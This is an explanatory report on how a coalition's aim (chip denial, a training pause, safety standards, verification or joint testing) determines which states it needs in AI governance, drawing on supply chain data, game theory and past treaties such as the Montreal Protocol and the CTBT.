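# How a Coalition's Goal Determines Which States It Needs in AI Governance

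## The AI capabilities that states hold

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is international because the companies that train the most capable systems, the factories that make their chips and the people who use the results are in different countries, and no government has authority over all of them. States therefore form coalitions, but for different purposes. Some want to keep advanced chips from a rival, while others want common safety rules or a shared way of testing new models. A state's value to such a coalition depends largely on what it can regulate under its own law, which varies greatly from state to state.

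The basic resource is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that can train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and its home state is the state whose law can bind it. A chokepoint is a step in making AI chips that only one or very few suppliers can perform. A chokepoint holder is a state with jurisdiction over such a supplier. If that state stops the supplier from selling, buyers have almost no other source.

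Jurisdiction can rest on a firm's headquarters or on its factory, and the two are often in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records them separately for 47 countries and territories, across 137 inputs to AI, from helium to data centre capacity. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of those inputs, and only one is supplied from Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms supply one input, but four are supplied from Vietnamese territory, including chip assembly and testing. The United States and China hold several positions in most or all parts of the chain, while most European countries hold several in fewer parts. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough on its own to establish government control, and this caveat applies to everything below.

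### How an AI chip is made

The first step in making AI chips is design, which engineers do with specialised software. MacroPolo's overview of the semiconductor industry lists the American software firms Cadence and Synopsys among the chokepoints. The largest designer of AI chips is Nvidia, in California. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts Nvidia's chips at over 60% of the world's AI compute. *AI chip sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks Nvidia and four other designers, which together account for the large majority of compute. Three of the others, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American. Google gets its chips through another American firm, Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that roughly 800,000 of them shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's H100, a 2023 chip that researchers use as a common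 unit. Huawei is the only Chinese company among the five, and an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has it producing less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a manufacturer. The manufacturer prints them onto thin silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that use it. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, puts ASML's market share at 100%. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo.

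Fabrication, the manufacture of the processor, is almost as concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Stanford HAI finds that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. According to MacroPolo, South Korea's Samsung is the only other company able to produce chips of the 5-nanometre generation or newer at scale, while China's SMIC is at the older 7-nanometre generation.

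Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, although TSMC is subject to Taiwanese law. TSMC is also moving some of its production to Arizona, where its first plant already makes 4-nanometre chips and it plans five more plants as part of a $165 billion investment. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so the location of production will change slowly.

AI processors need fast memory beside them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically so that data can move in and out quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. CNAS traces this to bankruptcies that cut the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. All three have effectively sold out of HBM, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and large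 customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

The steps also depend on one another. Garg (2026) reports in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* that SK Hynix plans to buy around $8 billion of ASML's EUV equipment by the end of 2027, so South Korea's position in memory depends partly on a Dutch supplier. After fabrication, a manufacturer must still join the processor and memory in a single package. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, which gives Taiwan leverage at a second step.

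China's strength lies further up the chip supply chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Where the frontier developers are

Most frontier developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the AI contest "fundamentally a two-country race" and puts the United States ahead in frontier models.

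Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, dividing multinational projects equally among the countries involved. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The database covers only a selection of models, so these totals don't measure a country's whole AI industry, but the gap between these two countries and the rest is too wide for the selection to explain much of it.

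Other countries have some of what a frontier developer needs. Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is in California. France has Mistral. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin School, describes Mistral's models as below the frontier but comparable to it, at lower cost. The paper also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It proposes that middle-sized powers pool their talent and computing power to build a frontier developer of their own, but no such project has yet caught up with the leading developers.

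### Who hosts the compute

A host state is a state with large AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns or rents them. Published figures for national shares of compute vary because researchers count different things.

The best-known estimates of shares of AI computing power come from Abecassis and colleagues, who give about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. They took these figures from Epoch AI's May 2025 data on the performance of known clusters (large groups of AI chips working together) by the country where they are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world total, though it described the distribution as broadly representative. A rough check also points to low coverage. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the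 United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries, which together make up about 8% of Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million for world capacity. China's share is especially uncertain, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, combines customs records with China's domestic production to track where chips ended up. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The same report puts the American share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It adds that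 China holds about 18% of chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

The 15% and 10% figures don't establish that China's share fell by a third, because one describes a sample of clusters and the other describes deliveries over several years. Smuggling makes China's share harder still to determine. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

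Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their chips may be in other countries, and other companies may use them. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. China's share is around 11%, measured by the electricity its chips draw, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data. The forecast assumes that Europe will hold around 5% in 2031, the same share that Abecassis and colleagues give for the EU in 2025.

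The concentration is more visible among the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

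New host states may still emerge. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and run with American partners, and a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea. It also included projects of a gigawatt or more in Saudi Arabia, France and India. Many of the planned sites were little more than announcements, and their completion dates were guesses. If these sites are completed, the Gulf states in particular will host a great deal of compute without having a frontier developer.

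### Markets and public testers

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Each country's spending on AI is harder to establish than the location of chips, but the size of its economy is a reasonable first guide. By that measure, the three largest markets are the United States, the European Union and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese demand gives Beijing little direct leverage over them, whereas the EU can attach conditions to the sale of AI to some 450 million people. China's six leading AI developers have revenue equal to about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

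Governments can also employ their own specialists to examine models for dangerous abilities. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models under European law. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India also have institutes, but their resources differ widely. China's counterpart is an association that links existing research institutions.

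### States against capabilities

The table compares the main holders of AI capabilities. The compute shares for the United States and China are Epoch AI's customs-based figures, while the EU's share comes from the older cluster data. The market column is a judgement based on the size of each economy.

| State or bloc | Chip supply chain | Frontier developers | Compute on its territory | Market for AI services | Public testing body |
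|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD); memory (Micron); some fabrication | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | 72% of deliveries since 2022 | Very large | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| China | Design (Huawei); older-generation fabrication (SMIC); rare earths | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | About 10% of deliveries since 2022 | Very large, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there | Association of existing institutions |
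| European Union | Lithography, through the Netherlands | Mistral, somewhat behind | About 5% in 2025 | Very large | AI Office |
| Netherlands | Lithography (ASML) | None | Small | Part of the EU market | Through the EU |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging (TSMC) | None | Small | Small | Government evaluation centre |
| South Korea | Memory (SK Hynix, Samsung); fabrication (Samsung) | None | Small, with a large site planned in 2025 | Medium | AI Safety Institute |
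| Japan | Smaller positions in many steps | None | Small | Medium | AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom | No firm that controls one of the steps above | Google DeepMind's base, under an American parent | Small | Medium | AI Security Institute |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No leading firm | None | Growing, with very large sites planned | Small | None prominent |

States might form a coalition on advanced AI for any of five aims. They may want to deny advanced chips to countries outside the group, chiefly through export controls. They may seek an agreed pause in training models above a set scale or capability. They may enforce safety standards by making access to their markets or technology depend on meeting shared rules. Rivals may want to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. And governments may test models together, pooling their experts and methods. No single column of the table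 is enough for all five aims. The Netherlands' control over lithography matters a great deal for denying chips but adds nothing to joint testing. Britain has much to offer in joint testing, although no British firm controls any of the chipmaking steps described above.

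## What it means for a coalition to need a state

The Netherlands matters for denying chips and Britain for joint testing. Game theorists have more exact terms than "matters" for describing which groups in a voting body can pass a motion and which members can stop one. The same terms apply to coalitions of states if we replace the motion with a practical result, such as keeping chips out of a country.

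A sufficient coalition is a group of states that can achieve the stated aim even if every state outside it works against that aim. It is minimal if it would no longer be sufficient after losing any one member. An aim can have several minimal sufficient coalitions, and they can differ in size. An indispensable state belongs to every sufficient coalition for the aim, so it can veto the aim by staying out. A blocking group is a set of states that can defeat the aim by staying out together, so an indispensable state is a blocking group of one. Any set that includes at least one state from each minimal sufficient coalition is a blocking group, because the remaining states cannot form a sufficient coalition without it.

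These terms only work when the aim specifies a quantity and a period. A state that can cut off a country's chip supply by itself this year may need partners to do so for ten years, because other states could build a rival supplier in the meantime.

### Six states and four aims

Consider a hypothetical world of six states. A and B have frontier developers. C is home to the only maker of a machine that every chip factory needs, a position similar to that of the Netherlands in lithography. D and E each have one of the only two makers of a vital component, and either maker could supply the whole world. F has no AI technology. A accounts for 30% of the market for AI services, B for 25%, C for 20%, F for 15%, and D and E for 5% each. In this world, A and B already own enough chips to keep training for years, nobody can replace the machine or the component in that time, and suppliers can stop their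 customers from passing chips on.

If the aim is to deny new chips to B, C can achieve it alone by refusing to sell its machine to anyone who supplies B. D and E, the component makers, can also achieve it, but only together, because B could buy from whichever of them kept selling. The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore C alone and D with E. No state is indispensable, so even C can't veto the denial. Blocking it requires C and either D or E to stay out. A has a frontier developer and the largest market, but it can contribute only by persuading other states.

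A and B are both indispensable to a training pause, because either could keep training if the other stopped. Together they form the only minimal sufficient coalition. The other four states can join, but they have no frontier training to halt.

Suppose instead that a standards club works once its members hold at least half the market. Eight minimal coalitions reach that mark:

- A and B (55%)
- A and C (50%)
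- A, D and F (50%)
- A, E and F (50%)
- B, C and D (50%)
- B, C and E (50%)
- B, C and F (60%)
- B, D, E and F (50%)

No state appears in all eight, so none has a veto. A and B together can block the club, because the other four hold only 45% of the market. A and C together hold half the market but can't block the club, because the other four hold the other half, which is enough.

No state has a veto here, but that depends on the threshold. A state with *s*% of the market becomes indispensable once the club needs more than (100 − *s*)%, because the other states together hold only that much. If the club needed 75%, A would be indispensable because the other five states hold 70%, but B would not be, because the others hold exactly 75% without it.

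Finally, suppose A and B will pause only if inspectors check them both, and the only inspectors both would accept come from F. The minimal sufficient coalition is then A, B and F, and F has the same veto as the two states with frontier developers. F loses this veto if another state earns the same trust.

| Aim | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Indispensable states | Smallest blocking groups |
|---|---|---|---|
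| Deny new chips to B | C; D and E | None | C and D; C and E |
| Pause frontier training | A and B | A, B | A; B |
| Club with at least half the market | Eight, of two to four states | None | A and B |
| Pause with inspections | A, B and F | A, B, F | A; B; F |

### Signatures and conduct

A pause requires B to stop training, but B could stop without signing anything. For example, A and C might tell B that C will sell it no more machines until it stops, and B might stop because it values its future supply of chips more than its current training runs. A and C still wouldn't be a sufficient coalition in the strict sense, because B has enough chips to keep training and might accept the loss, so their plan depends on a guess about what B will prefer.

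The economist Scott Barrett explains when such a guess is reasonable in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A threat has to be severe enough that the target does better by cooperating than by suffering the punishment. It also has to be credible, meaning that the states making the threat do better by carrying it out than by not doing so. Making a threat more severe tends to make it less credible, because a harsher punishment usually hurts the punishers more as well.

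The Atlantic tuna convention shows how a credible threat can be too weak. Its members restricted trade with countries that overfished, but only about 35 countries were members. A fishing country with a large home market, or with customers among the non-members, could ignore the restrictions. B would be in a similar position if A and C merely closed their own markets to its AI services, since it would keep its home market and could still sell to D, E and F.

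A coalition can also pay states for the conduct it needs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990 it also compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The fund for this had raised $1.6 billion when Barrett wrote, and its donors had largely paid what they owed.

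Some states are willing to act but can't. The World Health Organization could not eradicate smallpox while the disease survived in any country, and several poor countries lacked the means to eliminate it. The preface to Barrett's volume suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Getting Sudan to sign an agreement or threatening it would not have helped.

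Pressure is also a poor way to get what F offers, because B's trust in F's inspectors depends on F taking part willingly. If A bullied F into sending them, B would have good reason to stop trusting them, and the coalition would lose the one thing it needed from F.

Signing an agreement doesn't guarantee that a state will comply with it. By 2009, 184 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but the journalist Moisés Naím observed in *Minilateralism* that many of them had missed their targets.

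### The weakest link, the best shot and the sum

Economists have a general explanation for why one aim needs every capable state and another needs only one. It concerns public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to provide them. The usual assumption was that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each party contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the contributions and *X* is the amount that everyone enjoys, three simple rules are:

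- summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest link, a circular island called Anarchia that is liable to flood. Each islander builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so a high dyke doesn't protect its owner if a neighbour has built a low one.

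Barrett applied the distinction to states, most fully in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, Barrett arranges public goods along a spectrum according to how many countries have to cooperate. The spectrum runs from goods that a single country can supply, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid, to goods that need every country, such as the eradication of a disease. Limits on greenhouse gases lie in between, because only total emissions matter and Monaco's make no practical difference to the total.

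The six-state example contains all three rules. A pause follows the weakest-link rule among the states that can train frontier models, so each of them is indispensable. The standards club needs its members' combined market share to pass a threshold, so many different combinations of states work. Denying chips combines the weakest-link rule with the remaining rule, under which the strongest contribution determines the outcome. Let *c*, *d* and *e* stand for how strictly C, D and E refuse to supply B, from 0 for open sale to 1 for complete refusal. The overall strictness of the denial is max(*c*, min(*d*, *e*)). The laxer of D and E determines how much of the component B can get, and the tighter of the restrictions on the machine and the component determines how many chips B ends up with. Adding a chokepoint can therefore make denial easier, whereas adding another supplier at an existing chokepoint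 makes it harder.

The rules also affect whether states will do their part. Hirshleifer expected free riding, or leaving the effort to others, to be mildest under the weakest-link rule. An islander who builds a low dyke gets flooded along with everyone else, so if all the others build high dykes, he is better off building one too. Under the best-shot rule, each party can hope that somebody else will take the shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for both predictions in the laboratory. According to *Flooding and the weak link game*, however, participants in many later experiments contributed little because they expected others to do the same, and a high dyke is wasted effort if a neighbour's is low.

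A difference in procedure probably explains part of this. Harrison and Hirshleifer had their subjects choose in sequence, so later players could see what earlier ones had done, whereas people who choose at the same time have to guess. This suggests that a pause would be safer for A and B to enter if each can watch the other stop.

That comparison assumes that A would want to pause if B did, which may not be true. Barrett makes the same point about disease. If the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have done so, countries only have to coordinate. If it gains more by saving itself the expense, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do, and they need some means of enforcement. The definitions of need identify A and B as the states that must stop, but they don't settle whether A and B want to.

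Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the weakest-link and best-shot rules as limiting cases of softer "weaker link" and "better shot" rules, under which the lowest or highest contribution counts most but the others still count. A pause would often follow the weaker-link rule. If a state outside the pause had a developer two years behind the frontier, the pause would still do some good until that developer caught up. Whether the coalition needs that state therefore depends on how long the pause is meant to last.

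### The group that starts and the group that succeeds

A coalition may be large enough to begin but too small to reach its aim. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if nobody else does. Suppose each state loses 10 by holding back, and every state in the world gains 4 for each state that holds back. A state acting alone has a net loss of 6, and two acting together have a net loss of 2 each. With three, each has a net gain of 2 (3 × 4 − 10), so three is the smallest viable group. In general, the number of states in the group must be larger than the loss from holding back divided by the gain from each state that does so, here 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5.

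Such a group is stable but fragile. An outsider gains 12 from the efforts of the three and pays nothing, so each member is tempted to leave. But if one left, the other two would lose money and stop too, leaving it with nothing. Members therefore stay as long as they believe that leaving would end the arrangement. No fourth state has a reason to join, because it would pay 10 to gain only 4 more. If there were twenty such states and all of them held back, each would gain 70, so the group of three is viable but leaves nearly all of that benefit unrealised.

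Political scientists took up the idea in a dispute over whether international cooperation needs a dominant power. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* recounts how hegemonic stability theory treated free trade as a public good whose reliable supply required a particular distribution of power. The theory relied on what economists call a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In 1985 Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states could cooperate in place of a single leader, and that the decline of a dominant power might even leave states better off. By this argument, a coalition needs the strongest state only if no group is viable without it, which can depend on the coalition's aim.

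To become successful, a viable group needs some mechanism that makes joining more attractive as membership grows. Barrett's best example is oil pollution at sea. Tankers used to carry oil and ballast water in the same tanks, and crews flushed the dirty water into the ocean. Early agreements limited how much they could release, but nobody could enforce the limits. In the 1970s a new convention required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and ports could turn away ships that lacked them. Each port that did so gave shipowners another reason to buy compliant tankers, and as these became common, enforcement cost the ports less. Once enough states took part, the market tipped toward compliant tankers. By November 2003 the convention had 127 parties, with almost 97% of the world's tonnage. States could have begun with any of several groups of ports, so long as the group was large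 enough to affect what shipowners bought.

Naím's 2009 essay is the best-known argument for starting with a few countries. The word "minilateralism" was already in academic use, but Naím popularized it and defined it as bringing in "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He calls this the magic number and says it varies with the problem. For trade he picks the G20, whose members account for 85% of the world economy. For climate change the number is about 20, because the 20 largest polluters emit 75% of greenhouse gases, and for nuclear proliferation it is 21. Naím argues that the original group should write the rules and then admit any country willing to follow them.

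The definition is incomplete as a rule for choosing members. It combines the smallest number of countries with the largest impact, but each extra country usually adds some impact, so nobody can apply it without first deciding how much impact is enough. The figures for trade and climate show how much the proposed members account for, but not whether that share would solve the problem or whether a smaller share would be enough. The number of members also doesn't show which countries could replace one another. In the six-state example, the magic number is two for both a club and a pause, but either A and B or A and C are enough for a club, while only A and B are enough for a pause.

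Naím expected excluded countries to call the approach undemocratic, but he thought ending the gridlock of large negotiations was worth that criticism. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) objected that Naím and others in the debate had almost entirely ignored questions of legality and norms. This objection is strongest when a small group wants outsiders to regard its rules as binding. It is weaker when the group controls a key resource, since C can withhold its machine without anybody's recognition. But a club that began with A and C would eventually want other states to accept its standards as fair.

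### Treaties that specified the members they needed

Diplomats face these questions whenever they decide how many ratifications should bring a treaty into force. Such a clause reassures each state that it won't be bound until enough others are too. It is in effect the negotiators' estimate of a sufficient coalition. They can state it as a share of some quantity or as a list of named states, and the choice determines which states get a veto.

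To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. By the same arithmetic as in the six-state club, only a country or group with more than a third of consumption could delay it. The treaty came into force at the start of 1989, less than sixteen months after its adoption. In Barrett's analysis, this requirement worked together with the trade restrictions. A country loses little trade by staying out of a small treaty but a lot by staying out of one that covers most of the market, so the requirement ensured that the restrictions would hurt countries outside the treaty from the first day. The economist William Nordhaus later proposed a climate club on a similar principle, with tariffs on countries outside it.

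The protocol's success was not due to the entry rule alone. Barrett cites a 1988 US government analysis, which estimated that the protocol's cuts would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times their cost even if no other country took part, and 170 times if the others did. The United States, the largest economy, therefore needed little persuading. Anomaly adds that cheap and effective substitutes for the chemicals existed, whereas replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive.

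The Kyoto Protocol also used a share, but with a different result. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The number of countries was easy to reach. The emissions requirement gave no single country a veto, since even without the United States, which had about 36% of those emissions, the others had 64%. But when the United States refused to ratify, Russia, with about 17%, became indispensable, because without both of them the remaining countries had only about 47%. A state's veto can therefore depend on who has already refused, and early refusals let later members demand more for joining.

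Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, and the treaty came into force the following year. Barrett calls this a success under the entry clause but a failure for the climate, because without the United States the protocol would make no material difference to the concentration of greenhouse gases. It also set emission limits for only 38 wealthy countries, leaving more than 150 others without limits. The negotiators had let the treaty take effect without all the countries it needed to achieve its goal.

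The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, can't come into force until 44 states listed by name have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these are the states that had nuclear research or power reactors at the time of the negotiations. The negotiators followed the weakest-link rule that a ban is only as good as the conduct of the least willing state able to test.

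Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists the requirement among the main points of dispute in the summer of 1996, when some negotiators warned that it would endanger the treaty. India, one of the 44, was already blocking the consensus that the Geneva negotiations needed. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. This allowed the treaty to be adopted without India's consent, but India could still prevent it from entering into force.

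Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Tonga isn't on the list of 44, so its ratification didn't bring the treaty closer to entering into force. Nine listed states are still missing, all named in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

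The vetoes also affect one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected. President Putin justified Russia's withdrawal as a way to correct the imbalance created when the US did not ratify. While one listed state stays out, another loses little by leaving, because the treaty would not have come into force anyway. The remaining members can only appeal to the states that are holding out. In a joint statement that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2025, governments urged the nine to ratify "without further delay".

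The treaty has done much better when judged by how states behave. Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and the mid-1990s, and fewer than 12 in the three decades since. Only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty's monitoring network is about 90% complete and detected every North Korean test. The United States and China have not openly tested for about thirty years, though neither has ratified the treaty. The list of 44 therefore included states whose ratification the aim did not require. Egypt, for example, has no nuclear weapons to test, but its failure to ratify keeps the treaty from taking effect just as China's does.

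Restraint without legal force is less secure, though. President Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing, although no test had followed by the autumn of 2026. Such restraint is also harder to verify. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), members can request on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force, and very small explosions may escape the sensors or look like earthquakes. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting such a test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, and no state has the right under the treaty to send inspectors to the site.

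## Denying advanced chips to outsiders

In the six-state example, a state with a unique machine could on its own cut off another state's chip supply. China, the main target of chip denial today, is a harder case because it can either buy finished chips from abroad or buy equipment and make its own, so a coalition has to restrict both.

Consider home production first. Each indispensable step in making a chip, such as lithography or memory, is a layer. As in the six-state example, every supplier within a layer has to refuse, but one fully closed layer can be enough, because the scarcest input limits how many chips the target can make. Let *h* be what the target's own industry can supply at a layer and *s* what foreign suppliers still sell it there, both measured in chips per year. Then:

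- yearly output = the smallest value of (*h* + *s*) across all layers

A coalition closes a layer by cutting foreign supply, *s*, to zero, but it can't directly control the target's own capacity, *h*. Suppose a country's own firms could supply enough lithography for 5,000 chips a year, enough memory for 10,000 and enough etching equipment for 90,000. If every foreign lithography supplier refuses to sell, the country can't make more than 5,000 chips a year. Closing memory as well wouldn't lower that limit. If the coalition closed only etching, the limit would be 90,000. Closing one layer is therefore enough if the target has little capacity of its own in that layer.

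Foreign factories depend on the same layers, so a supplier at any layer could also stop sales of finished chips. To do so, it would have to sell only to customers that refuse to supply the target. The Netherlands would have to threaten to stop selling machines and spare parts to TSMC and Samsung, a much bigger step than refusing to sell machines to China.

### Which states could close a layer

The value of closing a layer depends on what China already has. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, judges that Chinese firms are at or near the standard advanced chips require in etching, which removes material from a wafer, and deposition, which adds it. They are much weaker in lithography, including the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Chinese factories use because they can't get EUV machines.

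| Layer | States that would have to refuse | China's own capacity | Main effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Huawei | Stops sales of American chips, but Chinese designers could still order from foreign factories |
| Fabrication, 5-nanometre or newer | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC, at 7 nanometres | Stops sales of the newest finished chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Little | Limits the AI chips that China makes |
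| EUV lithography | Netherlands | None in commercial use | Keeps Chinese factories on older methods |
| DUV lithography | Netherlands, Japan | Weak | Limits expansion at those factories |
| Etching and deposition | United States, Japan | At or near the required standard | Slows production |

Chip denial doesn't in principle need every state that holds a chokepoint, contrary to a common claim. Taiwan and South Korea could stop sales of the newest finished chips without the United States by closing fabrication, at least while TSMC's American plants follow Taiwanese rules. The United States and South Korea could get the same result without Taiwan through controls on memory, if they forbade customers to resell it to China inside finished chips. The Netherlands could in principle act alone by threatening the chipmakers.

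Which states a coalition needs to limit China's home production depends on how long the denial has to last. Cutting off foreign high-bandwidth memory might be enough for a year or two, since Huawei's processors depend on it. Over ten years, Chinese memory makers could probably learn to produce it in quantity if they could still buy lithography machines. The Netherlands, which supplies such machines, is therefore close to indispensable for a long denial, though replaceable for a short one.

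### Stockpiles, resale and rented computing

The basic argument assumes that closing a layer of the supply chain stops supply at once and that the layer stays closed. The first assumption fails when buyers have stockpiled. CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese memory makers, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. A ban on new machines would therefore have little effect on their growth before about 2029.

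The best reason to close more than one layer is that each closure can limit output at a different time. Suppose the hypothetical country has stockpiled enough lithography machines to make 60,000 chips a year. Its own memory industry can supply 10,000 chips this year and adds capacity for another 20,000 each year. If foreign suppliers close only lithography, the country can make 60,000 chips a year from the start. If they close only memory, output starts at 10,000 and keeps growing. If they close both, output starts at 10,000 and stops growing at 60,000 after two and a half years, because memory limits it at first and lithography limits it later.

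Resale undermines the second assumption. Any country whose companies buy advanced chips and resell them becomes another supplier of finished chips, whether or not it has a chip industry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which would make China's total about 50% larger than it would be without smuggling. A coalition of only chokepoint holders would leave out the transit states, where officials can use customs checks and company registries to find out who is really buying.

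Exporters can do some of this work. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips or checking inventories of them. Nvidia will also require some data centre companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. If tracking works, a coalition needs less information from transit states, but it still needs their courts and police to seize chips or punish resellers on their territory.

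Renting raises a different problem, because the chips never enter the target country. A Chinese developer can train a model in a data centre abroad and bring the model home. IO+ reports that the Commerce Department recently closed a loophole that had allowed this, though exemptions remain. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also addresses remote access. An exporter can forbid such rentals as a condition of sale, but the host state is better placed to find out who is behind a customer account. A long denial would therefore need the cooperation of host states. These would include the UAE, which has no leading chip firm, if the large data centres planned there are built.

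These additions don't make every state necessary, but the coalition needs more members if it will tolerate less leakage. A transit state that handles a few hundred chips a year matters little if the goal is to keep China's total compute well below America's. However, a single large host state outside the coalition could be enough to defeat the goal of preventing a Chinese developer from training even one frontier model.

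### The controls since 2022

The United States began controlling AI chip exports in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department then tightened the rules each year through 2024, adding high-bandwidth memory that December. ChinaTalk finds no substantive update since then.

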